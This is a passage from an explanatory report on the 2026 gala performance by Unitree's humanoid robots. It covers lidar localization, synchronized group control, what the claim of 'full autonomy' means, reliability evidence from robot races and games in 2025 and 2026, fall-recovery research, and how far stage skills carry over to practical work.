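Here *x*ₚ is the prediction, *x*ₗ is the lidar measurement, and σₚ and σₗ are their typical errors. Suppose the robot's predicted distance from the edge of the stage is 2.00 metres, and the lidar measures 2.12 metres with a typical error of 3 centimetres. During gentle steps, the prediction's typical error might be only 1 centimetre. *K* is then 0.1, and the combined estimate is 2.01 metres. After a flip, the prediction's typical error might be 10 centimetres, which raises *K* to 0.92 and the estimate to 2.11 metres.

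The filter therefore relies most on lidar just after a flip, when lidar is also more likely to be wrong. Many lidars take about a tenth of a second to complete a scan. In the half-metre flip from the earlier example, the robot turns 58 degrees in that time, so the scan is distorted unless the software corrects for the rotation. For part of the flip, the lidar may scan mostly floor and ceiling.

To match a scan to the map, the software usually starts from the predicted position and looks for the best fit nearby. If the prediction is too far off, the software may match the scan to the wrong part of the map or find no match, which engineers call losing tracking.

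The prediction also gets less accurate while the robot is in the air. With no foot on the floor, the joint angles don't show how far the robot has travelled, so the software relies on its estimate of the take-off speed. Any error in that estimate makes the error in predicted position grow until the robot lands. If the foot slides on landing, software that assumes a planted foot adds further error.

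After a backflip, the robot can use gravity to correct its estimate of how far it has tipped, but gravity can't help it work out which way it is facing after a spin on the floor. The airflare of seven and a half turns adds up to 2,700 degrees, mostly around a vertical axis. A gyroscope error of 0.2% would put the estimated heading off by 5.4 degrees, and a robot that then ran 5 metres would end up 47 centimetres to one side. Lidar can correct the heading if it still has a good view of the stage.

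In its statement on the show, Unitree says that it uses AI to process the proprioceptive data before combining them with lidar data, and that the system processes information about the surroundings hundreds of times a second. The company says this should prevent the loss of tracking that affects traditional methods during flips. A trained network could plausibly help by recognising a sliding foot or a hard landing from the joint data. But the statement gives no measured position error, so outsiders can't tell whether the robots returned to within 2 or 20 centimetres of their marks.

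Unitree also told the newspaper Global Times that the stage layout changed often and that performers and props got in the way of the lasers, according to *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo* (Tao, 2026). A child standing in front of a robot hides part of the scenery, and a moving staff adds points that aren't on any map.

AgiBot, a rival company, coordinated a larger group without relying on laser maps. On 24 October 2026, 110 of its humanoids danced and changed formation in Jinan, setting a Guinness world record. Global Times' *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* (2026) reports that they used ultra-wideband positioning, which AgiBot describes as accurate to within centimetres. Such systems usually calculate a robot's distance from fixed beacons by timing short radio pulses. They don't have to match distorted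 scans after a flip, though bodies can still block or reflect the signals. Someone also has to install the beacons first, whereas Unitree's robots carried their lidars.

### One schedule for two dozen robots

To stay in formation, a robot has to know its own position and reach each place at the same moment as the others reach theirs. Unitree calls the system that coordinates this "cluster control". The company told Global Times that a central station sends out the paths and sequences of moves, and that each robot carries them out, monitors itself, and returns to the formation if it strays.

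Balance control has to run on the robot because a correction that arrives late won't prevent a fall. A central computer could in principle send every joint command, but it would have to receive sensor data from 24 robots and send commands back to each one dozens of times a second over a wireless network. A schedule is much easier to send because the robots can receive it in advance.

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has given a fuller account of a similar system. In Workers' Daily's *活力中国调研行* (2026), the centre describes a shared high-precision clock that triggers moves, changes of gait and paths on all its robots. One layer of software plans the formation and routes for the whole group. Another layer, on each robot, corrects that robot's path to within centimetres as it moves. The robots also share their current state with one another over a network.

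A shared clock helps because wireless messages don't all arrive at the same time. If a "run now" command reached one robot after 20 milliseconds and another after 150, the second would be 52 centimetres behind at 4 metres per second. If the station sends the starting time a few seconds early, each robot can wait for its own clock to reach that time. An ordinary quartz clock that gains or loses 20 millionths of a second every second would be only 6 milliseconds off after five minutes.

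Robots that start together may still move differently. Zhang Xiangyu, a navigation engineer at the Beijing centre, kept 50 humanoids in formation at the opening of the second World Humanoid Robot Games. He told China Youth Daily (2026), in *让人形机器人具备发达的“小脑”*, that some robots' position estimates fluctuate, some turn slightly late, and some slow down because of the floor or their own safety rules. His team set the overall timing, target formation and safety limits for the group, then let each robot adjust its path and speed within them.

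Although Zhang's robots walked while Unitree's ran and flipped, the same division of work could explain why the robots in the 2026 act took off together for a backflip but landed at different times. A shared schedule can align the take-offs, but it doesn't control how long each robot stays in the air.

### What the 0.1-second figure means

Published accounts disagree about what Unitree's figure of 0.1 seconds measures. CGTN treats it as the accuracy of the performance. Deep News reports that staff adjusted the timing of moves in steps as small as 0.1 seconds, which describes how finely they edited the routine. A Unitree engineer told 陈, 杨 and 马 that dozens of robots stayed synchronised to within milliseconds.

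These figures may describe different things. The robots' clocks could agree to within a few milliseconds even if the robots, or the children beside them, moved a tenth of a second early or late. The next table shows what each timing error would look like on stage.

| Timing error | Walking at 1 m/s | Running at 4 m/s | Half-metre flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1 mm | 4 mm | 0.6° |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 cm | 4 cm | 6° |
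| 100 milliseconds | 10 cm | 40 cm | 58° |

If all the robots are a tenth of a second late, the formation misses the beat but keeps its shape, whereas a single late robot makes the line look uneven. Timing differences between robots are most dangerous where paths cross. Suppose two running robots are due to pass through the same point 0.3 seconds apart, with the first 1.2 metres past it when the second arrives. If the first is 0.1 seconds late and the second 0.1 seconds early, that distance shrinks to 40 centimetres, roughly the width of a robot.

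The claim of millisecond accuracy is therefore plausible for the clocks and the start of each move, but much less plausible for whole bodies in motion. Chinese television usually runs at 25 frames a second, or one frame every 40 milliseconds, so viewers can't confirm the claim from the broadcast.

### What "fully autonomous" leaves to people

Unitree repeated the phrase in a post on X, and Daily Dot (2026) reported that sceptics doubted it. They might question whether people were operating the robots remotely, as in the boxing tournament of May 2025, or whether a robot that follows a script counts as autonomous at all.

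Direct remote control probably doesn't explain the flips. The leg pushes off for about a fifth of a second, roughly the time a person takes to react to something they see, so an operator could start a flip but couldn't react in time to correct the take-off. One performer in a motion-capture suit could in principle supply movements for several robots to copy, but the performer would have to do the flips, and each robot would still have to balance on its own.

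A week after the gala, Unitree released a video of 49 G1s doing synchronised martial arts at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing. The 40-second clip carried a label saying it was real and not AI-generated, according to PTI's *Humanoid robots stage martial arts show in Beijing* (2026). A company representative told Global Times that the robots used the same cluster control platform as at the gala. Staff said the robots performed without remote manual control and followed "pre-programmed instructions". If a robot landed badly after a flip, its onboard software could restore its balance.

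This is the company's own testimony, but it is a useful admission as well as a denial. It rules out a person with a joystick and confirms that there was a script. The published accounts of the gala suggest a similar division of decisions:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Moves and story | Unitree and the gala's directors |
| Timing | Unitree's staff, in steps as small as 0.1 seconds |
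| Formations and routes | Unitree's team and its planning software |
| Sending out routes and sequences | A central station |
| Joint commands and balance | Each robot's controller |
| Return to the planned position | Each robot's localization and control software |
| Stopping in an emergency | Not disclosed |

It is uncertain how much of the route planning people did by hand. The engineer who spoke to 陈, 杨 and 马 said the system automated the whole process, from arranging moves and designing formations to coordinating the robots live. CGTN also mentions real-time planning. Software would help, since there are about 6 × 10²³ ways to assign 24 robots to 24 places. But a program that finds good routes between two formations is still carrying out a plan that people chose.

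Unitree later released software that shows how such a division can work. DoNews' *宇树UniUni免费开放* describes UniUni, a free program for groups of G1s and H2s that came out on 16 October 2026. Users arrange moves on a timeline and draw paths on a map, much like editing a video. In Unitree's demonstration, the program generates a yangko for six robots, and the user adjusts its timing and transitions. One click starts the whole group, and another stops it in an emergency.

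UniUni is a later product and may differ from the gala system. Still, it would be surprising if Unitree had put running robots among children without any way to stop them. An emergency stop wouldn't make the performance remote-controlled, but it matters to the claim of full autonomy. A person who could halt the robots, restart a section or remove one robot would have had some control, even if nobody used it that night.

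DoNews points out that UniUni cannot reassign tasks, and that the other robots don't take over if one drops out. It contrasts this with SoNS, a research system in which robots form and rearrange a temporary chain of command among themselves. The SoNS researchers tested some tasks on real ground and flying robots, and simulated groups of up to 250 robots. By that standard, a formation that people planned in advance shows good coordination but little group decision-making.

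Wang used "fully autonomous" more narrowly than the headlines did. China Daily's *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala* reports that he applied it to the cluster control technology, which moved the robots between positions. Unitree has since used the phrase in a stricter sense. On 7 September 2026, it announced the first "fully autonomous" fighting by a humanoid. *首次实现全自主搏击* (沈, 2026) reports that the robot punched, blocked and dodged without remote control or a preset script. The kung fu routine would not meet that definition, because it had a script.

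### Whether the robots could change direction

Georg Stieler, who heads robotics and automation at a technology consultancy, made the sharpest criticism of the gala robots' autonomy. He told The Irish Times, in *China's robots can dance. What else can they do?*, that the robots had trained for a routine hundreds or thousands of times and "you could not just tell them to change direction". He said such dances involve imitation, a controller that keeps the robot balanced, and very little perception of the surroundings. But he also called the one-year jump in performance "striking", according to The Standard's *Chinas humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime*.

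Wang told 36Kr that the robots could run along "arbitrary trajectories" at up to 4 metres per second. This seems to contradict Stieler, but they may both be right if Wang meant the preparation and Stieler meant the performance. Perhaps a choreographer could draw any reasonable path before the show, but the robots could not accept a new one halfway through.

Friction limits how "arbitrary" a running formation can be. A robot running in a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 4 metres per second, a curve with a radius of 4 metres requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.41, and one with a radius of 2 metres requires 0.82. A robot must therefore slow down for tight turns to keep its feet from slipping.

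Wang's claim is more convincing for running. Unitree's separate model for running has to steer the robots towards their target positions. When robots drift and return to formation, they change direction slightly, even though nobody recorded that exact correction. Sending a new target during a run would be a fairly small step, although the group's planner would then have to keep the other robots out of the way.

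Stieler's point is stronger for the martial arts. A robot midway through an airflare cannot simply switch to a table vault, because each move needs its own starting position and momentum. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, told 陈, 杨 and 马 that robots in unfamiliar homes would need to respond to spoken instructions rather than rely on prearranged sequences.

Stieler is only partly right about perception. If Unitree's account is correct, the robots used lidar throughout the act. But they needed it mainly to locate themselves on a stage they had already mapped, which is much easier than recognising an unexpected object and deciding how to respond.

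A few tests with the gala software, run without further training, would settle most of this:

| Test | What success would show |
|---|---|
| An outsider draws a new route just before the start | The robots can follow paths they have not rehearsed |
| An outsider changes one robot's target during a run | That robot can change direction on command |
| The testers remove a robot and leave its place empty | The group can rearrange itself |
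| The testers cut the link to the central station | The robots can continue without new instructions |

Passing the last test would show that a robot can perform without live control, but not that it can make new decisions, because a robot that has stored its whole routine could also finish it without the link. For the gala itself, the best evidence would be a time-stamped record of every message sent to the robots, which would show whether anyone intervened and whether the paths changed during the act.

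### Seeing the table or running to a mark

The table vaults are a good test of how much the robots perceived. CGTN reports that the robots could judge their position relative to obstacles at speed and adjust their gait to clear them. Unitree told Global Times that "relative localization" could help robots navigate complex surroundings. Both descriptions suggest the robots measured where the tables were, but neither rules out a simpler method.

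A robot can work out its distance from a table without detecting the table. If the map puts the table 8.0 metres from the edge of the stage and the robot is at 6.5 metres, the table is 1.5 metres away. The robot can then lengthen or shorten its steps to take off from the right place, and to a viewer it looks the same as a robot that is detecting the table.

The difference appears only if the table is out of place. Suppose a stagehand leaves it 20 centimetres too far away. A robot that relies on the map still takes off at the planned spot, so its hands come down 20 centimetres short, whereas one that detects the table with its lidar can move its take-off point by the same distance.

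For a rehearsed show, the map would often be enough. The crew could mark each table's place on the floor to within a centimetre or two, which may be smaller than the robot's own position error. But every robot that vaults pushes on the table, and a light table might slide over repeated vaults. Unitree would then have had a good reason to measure the tables' positions live, unless the crew had fixed them to the floor. On the evidence published so far, it is slightly more likely that the robots relied on the map, because it would have been sufficient and nobody has shown them clearing a table in an unexpected place.

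Testers could find out by moving the table a random distance of up to 30 centimetres before each run, without updating the map, and measuring where the robot takes off. They would start with small shifts and a padded table. If the take-off point moves by about as much as the table, the robot is detecting the table, but if it stays where it was, the robot is running to a preset position.

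## Judging reliability: the falls of 2025 and since

Many people first saw humanoid robots in 2025 in videos of them falling over. *China's humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips* (Ngo, 2026) contrasts the 2026 gala with the yangko dance and with a half marathon in April 2025, when robots stumbled, crashed and broke down. But other companies and universities built most of the robots that people remember from that race, and Unitree did not enter a team. The clips are therefore poor evidence of how reliable Unitree's robots were in 2025, and one successful broadcast is weak evidence for 2026.

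### The Beijing half marathon, April 2025

On 19 April 2025, humanoid robots raced 21 kilometres in Beijing's E-Town district, on a track beside the human runners. The course included nine-degree slopes, gravel and grass, according to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025). Teams could change batteries or send in a substitute robot, with time penalties.

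Twenty-one robots started Beijing's humanoid half-marathon, and four finished within the four-hour limit (Bloomberg, *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart*, 2025). Ngo's *70% of humanoids fail to finish world's first humanoid half-marathon* (2025) reports six finishers, perhaps including robots that came in late. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Beijing government, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing*, 2025). A man ran ahead of it with a signalling device on his back, and the robot copied his movements. People running alongside steered most of the other robots with joysticks.

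The table lists the mishaps that Bloomberg describes in most detail.

| Robot | Maker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Unitree (a customer ran it) | Fell at the starting line |
| Huan Huan | Not named | Collapsed soon after the start, scattered its armour and dropped out |
| A giant robot with fans on its arms | Not named | Lost control, hit a barricade and dropped out |
| Little Giant, 75 cm tall | College students | Paused with smoke coming from its head |
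| Tiangong Ultra | Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | Fell once, and won |

Some robots lost their balance, but Ngo blames most of the dropouts on batteries, overheating and structural failures, including heads and limbs that came off. Some robots were also too slow to finish. Covering the course in four hours required an average speed of 5.3 kilometres per hour. Little Giant walked at 2.3 kilometres per hour and would have needed more than nine hours, so its team had planned to cover only the first three miles.

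The G1's fall drew attention because the gala had made Unitree famous. The company told TechNode that it had no team in the race and that a third party had caused the fall by "mishandling" the robot. Bloomberg reports a more specific explanation from Unitree, that a client had run the G1 without the company's algorithms. Unitree has an obvious interest in blaming the customer, but the explanation is plausible because buyers of the programmable G1 can install their own controllers. If it is right, the race tested someone else's software on Unitree's hardware.

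### The World Humanoid Robot Games, August 2025

Four months later, more than 500 robots from 280 teams competed in 26 events at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing's Olympic speed skating hall. This time Unitree entered its own team. Its H1 won the 1,500 metres at an average of 3.8 metres per second, with a person steering it by remote control, Wang told Qiao (2025) in *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*. The company also won the 400 metres, the relay and the 100-metre obstacle race. Besides Unitree's four golds, independent teams using the G1 won a gold, a silver and a bronze (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

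The videos that spread from the games mostly showed other robots. Smithsonian magazine's *World's First 'Robot Olympics' Featured Soccer, Kickboxing and Lots of Falling Down* (2025) reports that in the 1,500 metres, one robot's head came off on a bend, another fell and lost an arm, and several never finished or never started. Popular Science's *The world's first robot games were a clumsy mess* (2025) describes a robot that fell on its face during a fashion show and lay there for about a minute before two people carried it off.

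Football produced many of the falls. Dawn's *Robots race, play football, crash and collapse at 'Olympics'* (2025) reports that four players collided and fell in a heap. All the robots in the finals were T1s from the Beijing company Booster Robotics (China Daily, 2025). They chose their own moves, but people often had to set fallen robots upright, as O'Connor (2025) notes in *Highlights & Laughs from the 1st World Humanoid Robot Games*.

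These accounts describe falls without counting them. The closest thing to a usable figure comes from the hurdles, because Qiao reports on every competitor. The robots from Unitree and PNDbotics, another Chinese company, finished, while the other six failed. Qiao treats the result as a sign that the robots' algorithms, movement and perception were not yet robust.

Unitree supplied the robots for the kickboxing, and Popular Science reports that they fell over when they missed a kick. A kick that lands passes much of its momentum to the target. After a miss, the robot has to stop its leg while standing on one foot, which twists the rest of its body. China Daily reports that robots in these fights got up unaided, so they were better at recovering from a fall than at avoiding one.

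### Which falls were Unitree's

Unitree's robots had accidents in 2025, and the company was responsible for some of them. Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) includes two from Unitree's own events. At a lantern festival in February, a few weeks after the yangko, an H1 lurched towards spectators behind a barrier. It had probably tripped on the barrier and flailed as it tried to regain its balance, though some viewers thought it was attacking. At the boxing tournament in May, a G1 fell after missing a side kick, and its opponent then tripped over it.

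| Event in 2025 | Robot | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern festival, February | H1 | Unitree | Stumbled towards the crowd |
| Half marathon, April | G1 | A customer | Fell at the start |
| Boxing tournament, May | G1s | People with remote controls, at Unitree's event | Falls during fights |
| Games, track events | Unitree's own entries | Unitree, by remote control in the 1,500 metres | Four gold medals |
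| Games, a track event | A Unitree robot | Not stated | Knocked down a staff member and ran on |
| Games, kickboxing | Robots from Unitree | Not stated | Fell after missed kicks |

A count of falls would not include the collision with the staff member that O'Connor describes, because the robot stayed on its feet. That collision is the most worrying entry in the table for an act with children on stage.

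### Why the clips are a poor match for the gala

The clips are misleading because the race was so long. The same robot can look unreliable in a long race and reliable in a short show. Tiangong Ultra fell once in about 161 minutes. If its chance of falling was the same in every minute, and a four-minute stage act was no harder than running, it would have fallen in only about one act in 40. The estimate is rough because it rests on one fall, and a backflip is much harder than running.

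A large event also gives editors plenty of falls to choose from. The August games had 487 matches, so even if a robot had fallen in only one match out of twenty, editors would have had about 24 clips. O'Connor saw robots at the same games land backflips and do impressive breakdancing, which the "stumbles to kung fu" story omits. Popular Science's review of the year's falls also includes a Russian robot and Tesla's Optimus, which have nothing to do with Unitree's progress.

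The gala clip has the opposite selection bias, because the falls in rehearsal were not broadcast. Anyone who compares the two clips is weighing the worst moments of a whole industry against the best of one company.

### The same events in 2026

Comparing two editions of the same event is fairer. The half marathon took place again on 19 April 2026 and the games from 22 to 26 August.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
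|---|---|---|
| Half marathon, teams | About 20 | More than 100 |
| Half marathon, winning time | 2:40:42 (Tiangong Ultra) | 50:26 (Lightning, from the phone maker Honor) |
| Games, robots | More than 500 | More than 2,000 |
| 100 metres | 21.50 s (Tiangong Ultra) | 8.64 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 (Unitree's H1) | 2:21.64 (Tianzhuo team) |

The half-marathon figures for 2026 come from Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), the 100-metre time from AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026), and the 1,500-metre times from the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). All three winning times in 2026 beat the human world records.

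The robots also had less human help. According to the organisers, 38% of the half-marathon entries ran autonomously, though on a course their teams had already mapped. At the games, the 400 metres, 1,500 metres and relay allowed no remote control or other human intervention (BBC Science Focus' *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* (2026)). The 100 metres also became fully autonomous (Beijing government (2026)).

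Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that many of the robots that ran in 2025 broke, while the 2026 ones were fast and held together. He credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" rather than a scientific advance. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, points to better cooling, because heat had limited how long motors could run hard. Honor's robot used liquid cooling. Better cooling helps much less in a performance of a few minutes than in a 50-minute run.

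Robots kept falling in 2026. In the half marathon, a Lightning robot hit a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright. Another robot fell flat at the start (PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon, defeating the human world record*). At the games, a robot fell in the 1,500-metre final (Prothom Alo, 2026). AP reports that sprinters crashed into padding and that staff carried almost all of them off on stretchers.

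The sprint crashes are partly due to the robots' speed. The 100-metre winner averaged 4.7 metres per second in 2025 and 11.6 in 2026. If both robots braked at 4 metres per second squared, the first would need 2.7 metres to stop and the second 16.7. The faster robot also has about six times as much kinetic energy per kilogram when it hits something. A sprinter that crashes in 2026 may therefore have better balance than one that stayed up in 2025, and a count of falls that ignores speed would miss the improvement.

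Most of these results are about other companies. The closest like-for-like comparison for Unitree is the H1 over 1,500 metres, which it ran in 6 minutes 34 seconds in August 2025. In April 2026, an H1 beat the human record of 3 minutes 26 seconds during qualifying for the half marathon, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree's humanoid robot breaks human 1,500-meter world record* (2026). The H1 was at least 1.9 times as fast after eight months, though Unitree may have changed the hardware. The half marathon was the first that Unitree entered with its own team (Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!*).

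Combat went less well. At the 2026 games, six months after the kung fu routine, a Unitree robot in the 80-kilogram class fell, stumbled and collapsed while attempting difficult moves, and it did not reach the last eight. Its trainer was still proud of it, TVB News reports in *12 gold medals awarded on second day of World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Unlike the robots in the gala routine, this one faced an opponent and had no fixed script.

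### How much one clean show proves

If the only fall in the 2026 routine was the scripted one, 24 G1s got through it without an unplanned fall. But 24 successes are compatible with a fairly high failure rate, so this isn't strong evidence of reliability.

Let *p* be the chance that one robot falls at some point in the routine. If the robots fail independently, the chance that none of the 24 falls is

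(1 − *p*)^24

The usual way to find the highest believable failure rate is to set the expression equal to 0.05, which makes a clean show a one-in-twenty event. This gives a *p* of about 12%. It is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so it is a limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives a quick approximation of 12.5%.

Unitree would have needed a much lower failure rate to be confident before the show. The next table gives the chance of a clean performance at different rates.

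| Chance that one robot falls | Falls per show, on average | Chance of a clean show | Chance of ten clean shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.9 | 5% | Almost none |
| 5% | 1.2 | 29% | Almost none |
| 1% | 0.24 | 79% | 9% |
| 0.2% | 0.05 | 95% | 62% |

For a 95% chance of a clean show, each robot can fall only about once in 500 performances. But even if each robot fell once in 50, the show would still be clean 62% of the time, so we can't tell from the broadcast alone whether Unitree reached the higher reliability or was lucky.

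The 12% limit would be higher if a shared fault could bring down several robots at once. In the extreme case where all 24 succeed or fail together, the show counts as one trial, and a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Rehearsals could narrow the range a great deal. Ten run-throughs by 24 robots without a fall would lower the limit from 12% to about 1.2%, and 59 would bring it to 0.2%. But G1s did fall while the team was preparing the show, and Unitree hasn't published how often or how close to the performance. Only full rehearsals with the final software and routine would count, since an early fall may have led the engineers to fix the problem. If the team used spares to replace any robots that malfunctioned in the last week, the 24 on stage were more reliable than G1s in general.

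A touring show would be better evidence of reliability than rehearsals on one stage, because each new venue has a different floor and lighting. Problems that affect all the robots at once could appear on any night. Unitree's robots have performed martial arts elsewhere since the gala, including on the American television show *America's Got Talent* on 8 September 2026 (People's Daily's *Unitree robots dazzle America's Got Talent with martial arts* (2026)). These appearances show that the robots can perform away from the gala stage, but calculating a failure rate would require a complete log of the shows, with the number of robots in each and every fall, replacement and human intervention.

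### The fall in the script

During the drunken boxing, one robot went down and got back up. A Reuters report carried by The Standard described this as a demonstration of "fault recovery", the ability to get up after a fall. Wang told 36Kr, in Cheng's English version, that the fall "was part of the storyline" and that the act needed some humour.

There is little reason to doubt the company's explanation that the fall was a joke. A company would have good reason to say this about an embarrassing accident, but the gala's technical director gave the same account, and the audience expects a drunken boxer to fall.

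A robot's scripted fall is very different from an accidental one. The engineers know when a scripted fall will happen, which way the robot will face and where its arms will be when it lands. The controller can follow a reference motion down to the floor and up again, as it does for a kick. After a slip, the robot may be lying on one arm with its legs crossed, a pose that isn't in any reference motion.

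Reuters was therefore wrong about what the scene showed, though Unitree's robots had got up from real falls while kickboxing at the 2025 games.

### How a robot learns to get up from any fall

Lei, Cao and colleagues, mainly from the Beijing Institute of Technology, trained a single controller for a G1 to do martial arts and get up after an unplanned fall (*KungfuAthleteBot*, 2026). The paper dates from October 2026, after the gala, so it explains how recovery can work rather than what Unitree ran there.

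An ordinary motion-tracking controller never learns to get up, because training stops each attempt as soon as the robot strays too far from the reference, as a robot on the floor always has. Lei and colleagues changed the training in three ways.

They first collected fallen poses by switching off all the robot's motors in simulation and letting it drop, with a different amount of friction each time. The robot came to rest on its front, back or side, or with its limbs twisted under it. Some training attempts then started from one of these poses, and the rest from a normal moment in the martial arts routine.

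They also added a second reward that applies only when the robot is down:

*r* = *r*ₜ + *I* × *r*ᵣ

Here *r*ₜ is the usual reward for following the reference, and *r*ᵣ is the reward for recovering, which depends partly on the body's height and angle. *I* is 1 when the robot's shoulders are much higher or lower than the reference's, and 0 otherwise. For example, *I* is 1 if the reference is standing with its shoulders a metre above the floor and the robot's are only 10 centimetres above it. In a scripted fall, the reference goes down too, so the difference stays small and *I* stays at 0. The formula therefore distinguishes accidental falls from scripted ones without manual labels.

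Finally, they gave the robot time. Once it is down, training allows it to stay far from the reference for up to 3 seconds before ending the attempt. When the researchers trained with random falls but without this allowance, every attempt ended after a single step.

The method needs no recordings of people getting up, and nobody has to switch the robot into a recovery mode. But the combined controller needed about 16,000 rounds of training to match the accuracy that a controller trained only to follow the routine reached in about 2,500. Both rewards for getting up were necessary. Without the height reward, the robot followed part of the routine but did not recover, and without the body-angle reward, training collapsed.

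The researchers compared their controller with earlier ones by starting each from the same fallen poses and timing how long the robot took to reach a stable standing posture. The robot then had to hold that posture for half a second.

| Method | Also performs a routine | Average time to stand |
|---|---|---|
| HumanUP | No | 6.7 s |
| Heracles | Yes | 2.5 s |
| HoST | No | 2.1 s |
| FIRM | No | 1.7 s |
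| BFM-Zero | Yes | 1.6 s |
| KungfuAthleteBot | Yes | 0.7 s |

On a real G1, the controller recovered from all four kinds of pose and resumed the routine. But the averages exclude attempts where the robot failed to stand, and the comparison doesn't include success rates, so a method that gets up very quickly nine times in ten would look better in this table than one that takes 2 seconds and never fails. The routine in these tests was a five-minute tai chi sequence, which is much easier to rejoin than a string of flips.

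Getting up faster isn't always better. Lei and colleagues warn that standing up violently wears out the motors and endangers people nearby, which would matter on a stage full of children. A fast recovery also wouldn't keep a running formation intact. At 4 metres per second, a robot that needs 0.7 seconds to stand ends up 2.8 metres behind, and a robot following 1.2 metres back reaches the fallen one in 0.3 seconds. The rest of the group would have to avoid it or stop.

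A robot also has to survive the fall before it can get up. Popular Science reports that Disney researchers trained one to fall in ways that reduce the impact, and that it showed no noticeable damage after people spent a day tripping it with a stick. Deng Huasheng of Unitree told China Daily that in combat sports a robot's durability is as crucial as its algorithms, because a structure that can't withstand impacts "will fall apart".

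### The H2-X accident

On 22 October 2026, a Unitree robot lost part of a leg when it failed a side flip during a kung fu demonstration at a conference and partner summit in Hangzhou. The robot was an H2-X, a full-size model that the company had unveiled the day before for security and rescue work. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) based its account on footage circulating online. Unitree had not commented publicly when the article appeared three days later.

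One day after the launch video showed the H2-X jumping from a platform about 4 metres high and doing a flip, the same model could not complete a flip from the floor in front of an audience. A robot as heavy as the standard H2 would land from about 4 metres with roughly 2,700 joules of energy, more than four times as much as when it tips over from standing.

Unlike the G1's fall in the half marathon, this accident happened at an event that bore Unitree's name, and the robot, an H2-X, had only just gone on sale. It shows that Unitree's full-size robots could still fail an acrobatic move in public eight months after the gala, and that such a failure can break a robot too badly for any recovery software to get it back on its feet.

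One accident doesn't give a failure rate, though, unless we also know how many attempts succeeded. If such robots fail a flip once in 500 attempts, there is an 18% chance of at least one failure in 100 demonstrations, and the failure is the one people share. The accident also doesn't show that the 2026 gala was a fluke. The H2-X is a new design, while Wang said that day that Unitree had built 10,000 to 20,000 G1s (Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026)). Engineers have had far longer to find the smaller G1's weak points.

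Some commenters on the Chinese social network Weibo blamed the motion algorithms for the failed flip, and others blamed a weak leg. If the leg gave way during take-off, that caused the failure. If it was intact until the robot hit the floor, the controller or the motors probably failed first, and the leg was then too weak for a bad landing. Global Times reported that the robot lost part of the leg after the failed flip, which fits the second explanation better, but only the robot's motor and sensor records could confirm it.

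## Judging usefulness: from a stage routine to work

Even a robot that never fell would be of little use outside entertainment unless the skills it learned for the stage helped it do other jobs. Wang Xingxing thinks many of those skills will help. The evidence by late 2026 supports him much more strongly on moving around than on handling objects, which most jobs require.

### Wang's case for teaching robots to move first

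Wang told 36Kr that mobility is a "necessary prerequisite" for useful robots, and that Unitree can raise their intelligence afterwards ("elevate" it, in Cheng's English version). There is a good physical argument for this order, because most work pushes or pulls on the worker. If a 35 kg G1 pulls a stiff drawer a metre above the floor with a force of 50 newtons, the centre of pressure under its feet moves towards the drawer by

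50 × 1 / (35 × 9.81) ≈ 0.15 m

That is probably beyond the robot's toes, so it has to lean back or take a step. A robot with poor balance can't open the drawer, however well it understands the request. The gala robots had to deal with the same kind of force when someone pulled on their staffs.

Wang calls the gala's group control and fast running "very practical" because robots that carry goods around a warehouse also have to reach the right places quickly, avoid each other and correct their positions after a bump.

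Acrobatics and work also benefit from the same kind of motor. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Sangbae Kim of MIT explains that robots with conventional motors broke when a learned movement went wrong. Newer electric motors give way a little on impact, and their current indicates how much force they are exerting. This helps a robot survive a bad landing and cope when its arm bumps into a shelf.

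Wang told 36Kr that robots still can't outperform people in many cases, and that Unitree has promoted humanoids to car factories since 2024 without achieving mass deployment. He expected good results within a year or two from guided tours and fairly fixed industrial settings. Homes are further off because each one is different and Unitree can't write a program for every household.

宇树科技 likens the system that controls a robot's movement to a "cerebellum" and the one that understands instructions and plans tasks to a "brain". The gala mostly showed the cerebellum. Unitree planned to spend 2.022 billion yuan, nearly half the money from its share sale, on AI models for robots, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). 郑's *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026) describes the plan as making up a shortfall in the brain.

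Wang defines the turning point as a robot carrying out 80% of spoken commands in a setting that is 80% unfamiliar. He told Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, that it could be two to ten years away.

### Why a flip can be easier than a chore

Two months before the gala, speakers at a Fortune conference warned against judging robots by their acrobatics. Gordon (2025), in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, reports that the investor Stephanie Zhan cited the computer scientist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that look hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed one of its robots skipping along a pavement and pointed out that it was interacting only with the ground. By contrast, a person climbing stairs or picking up a bottle continuously uses vision to correct the movement.

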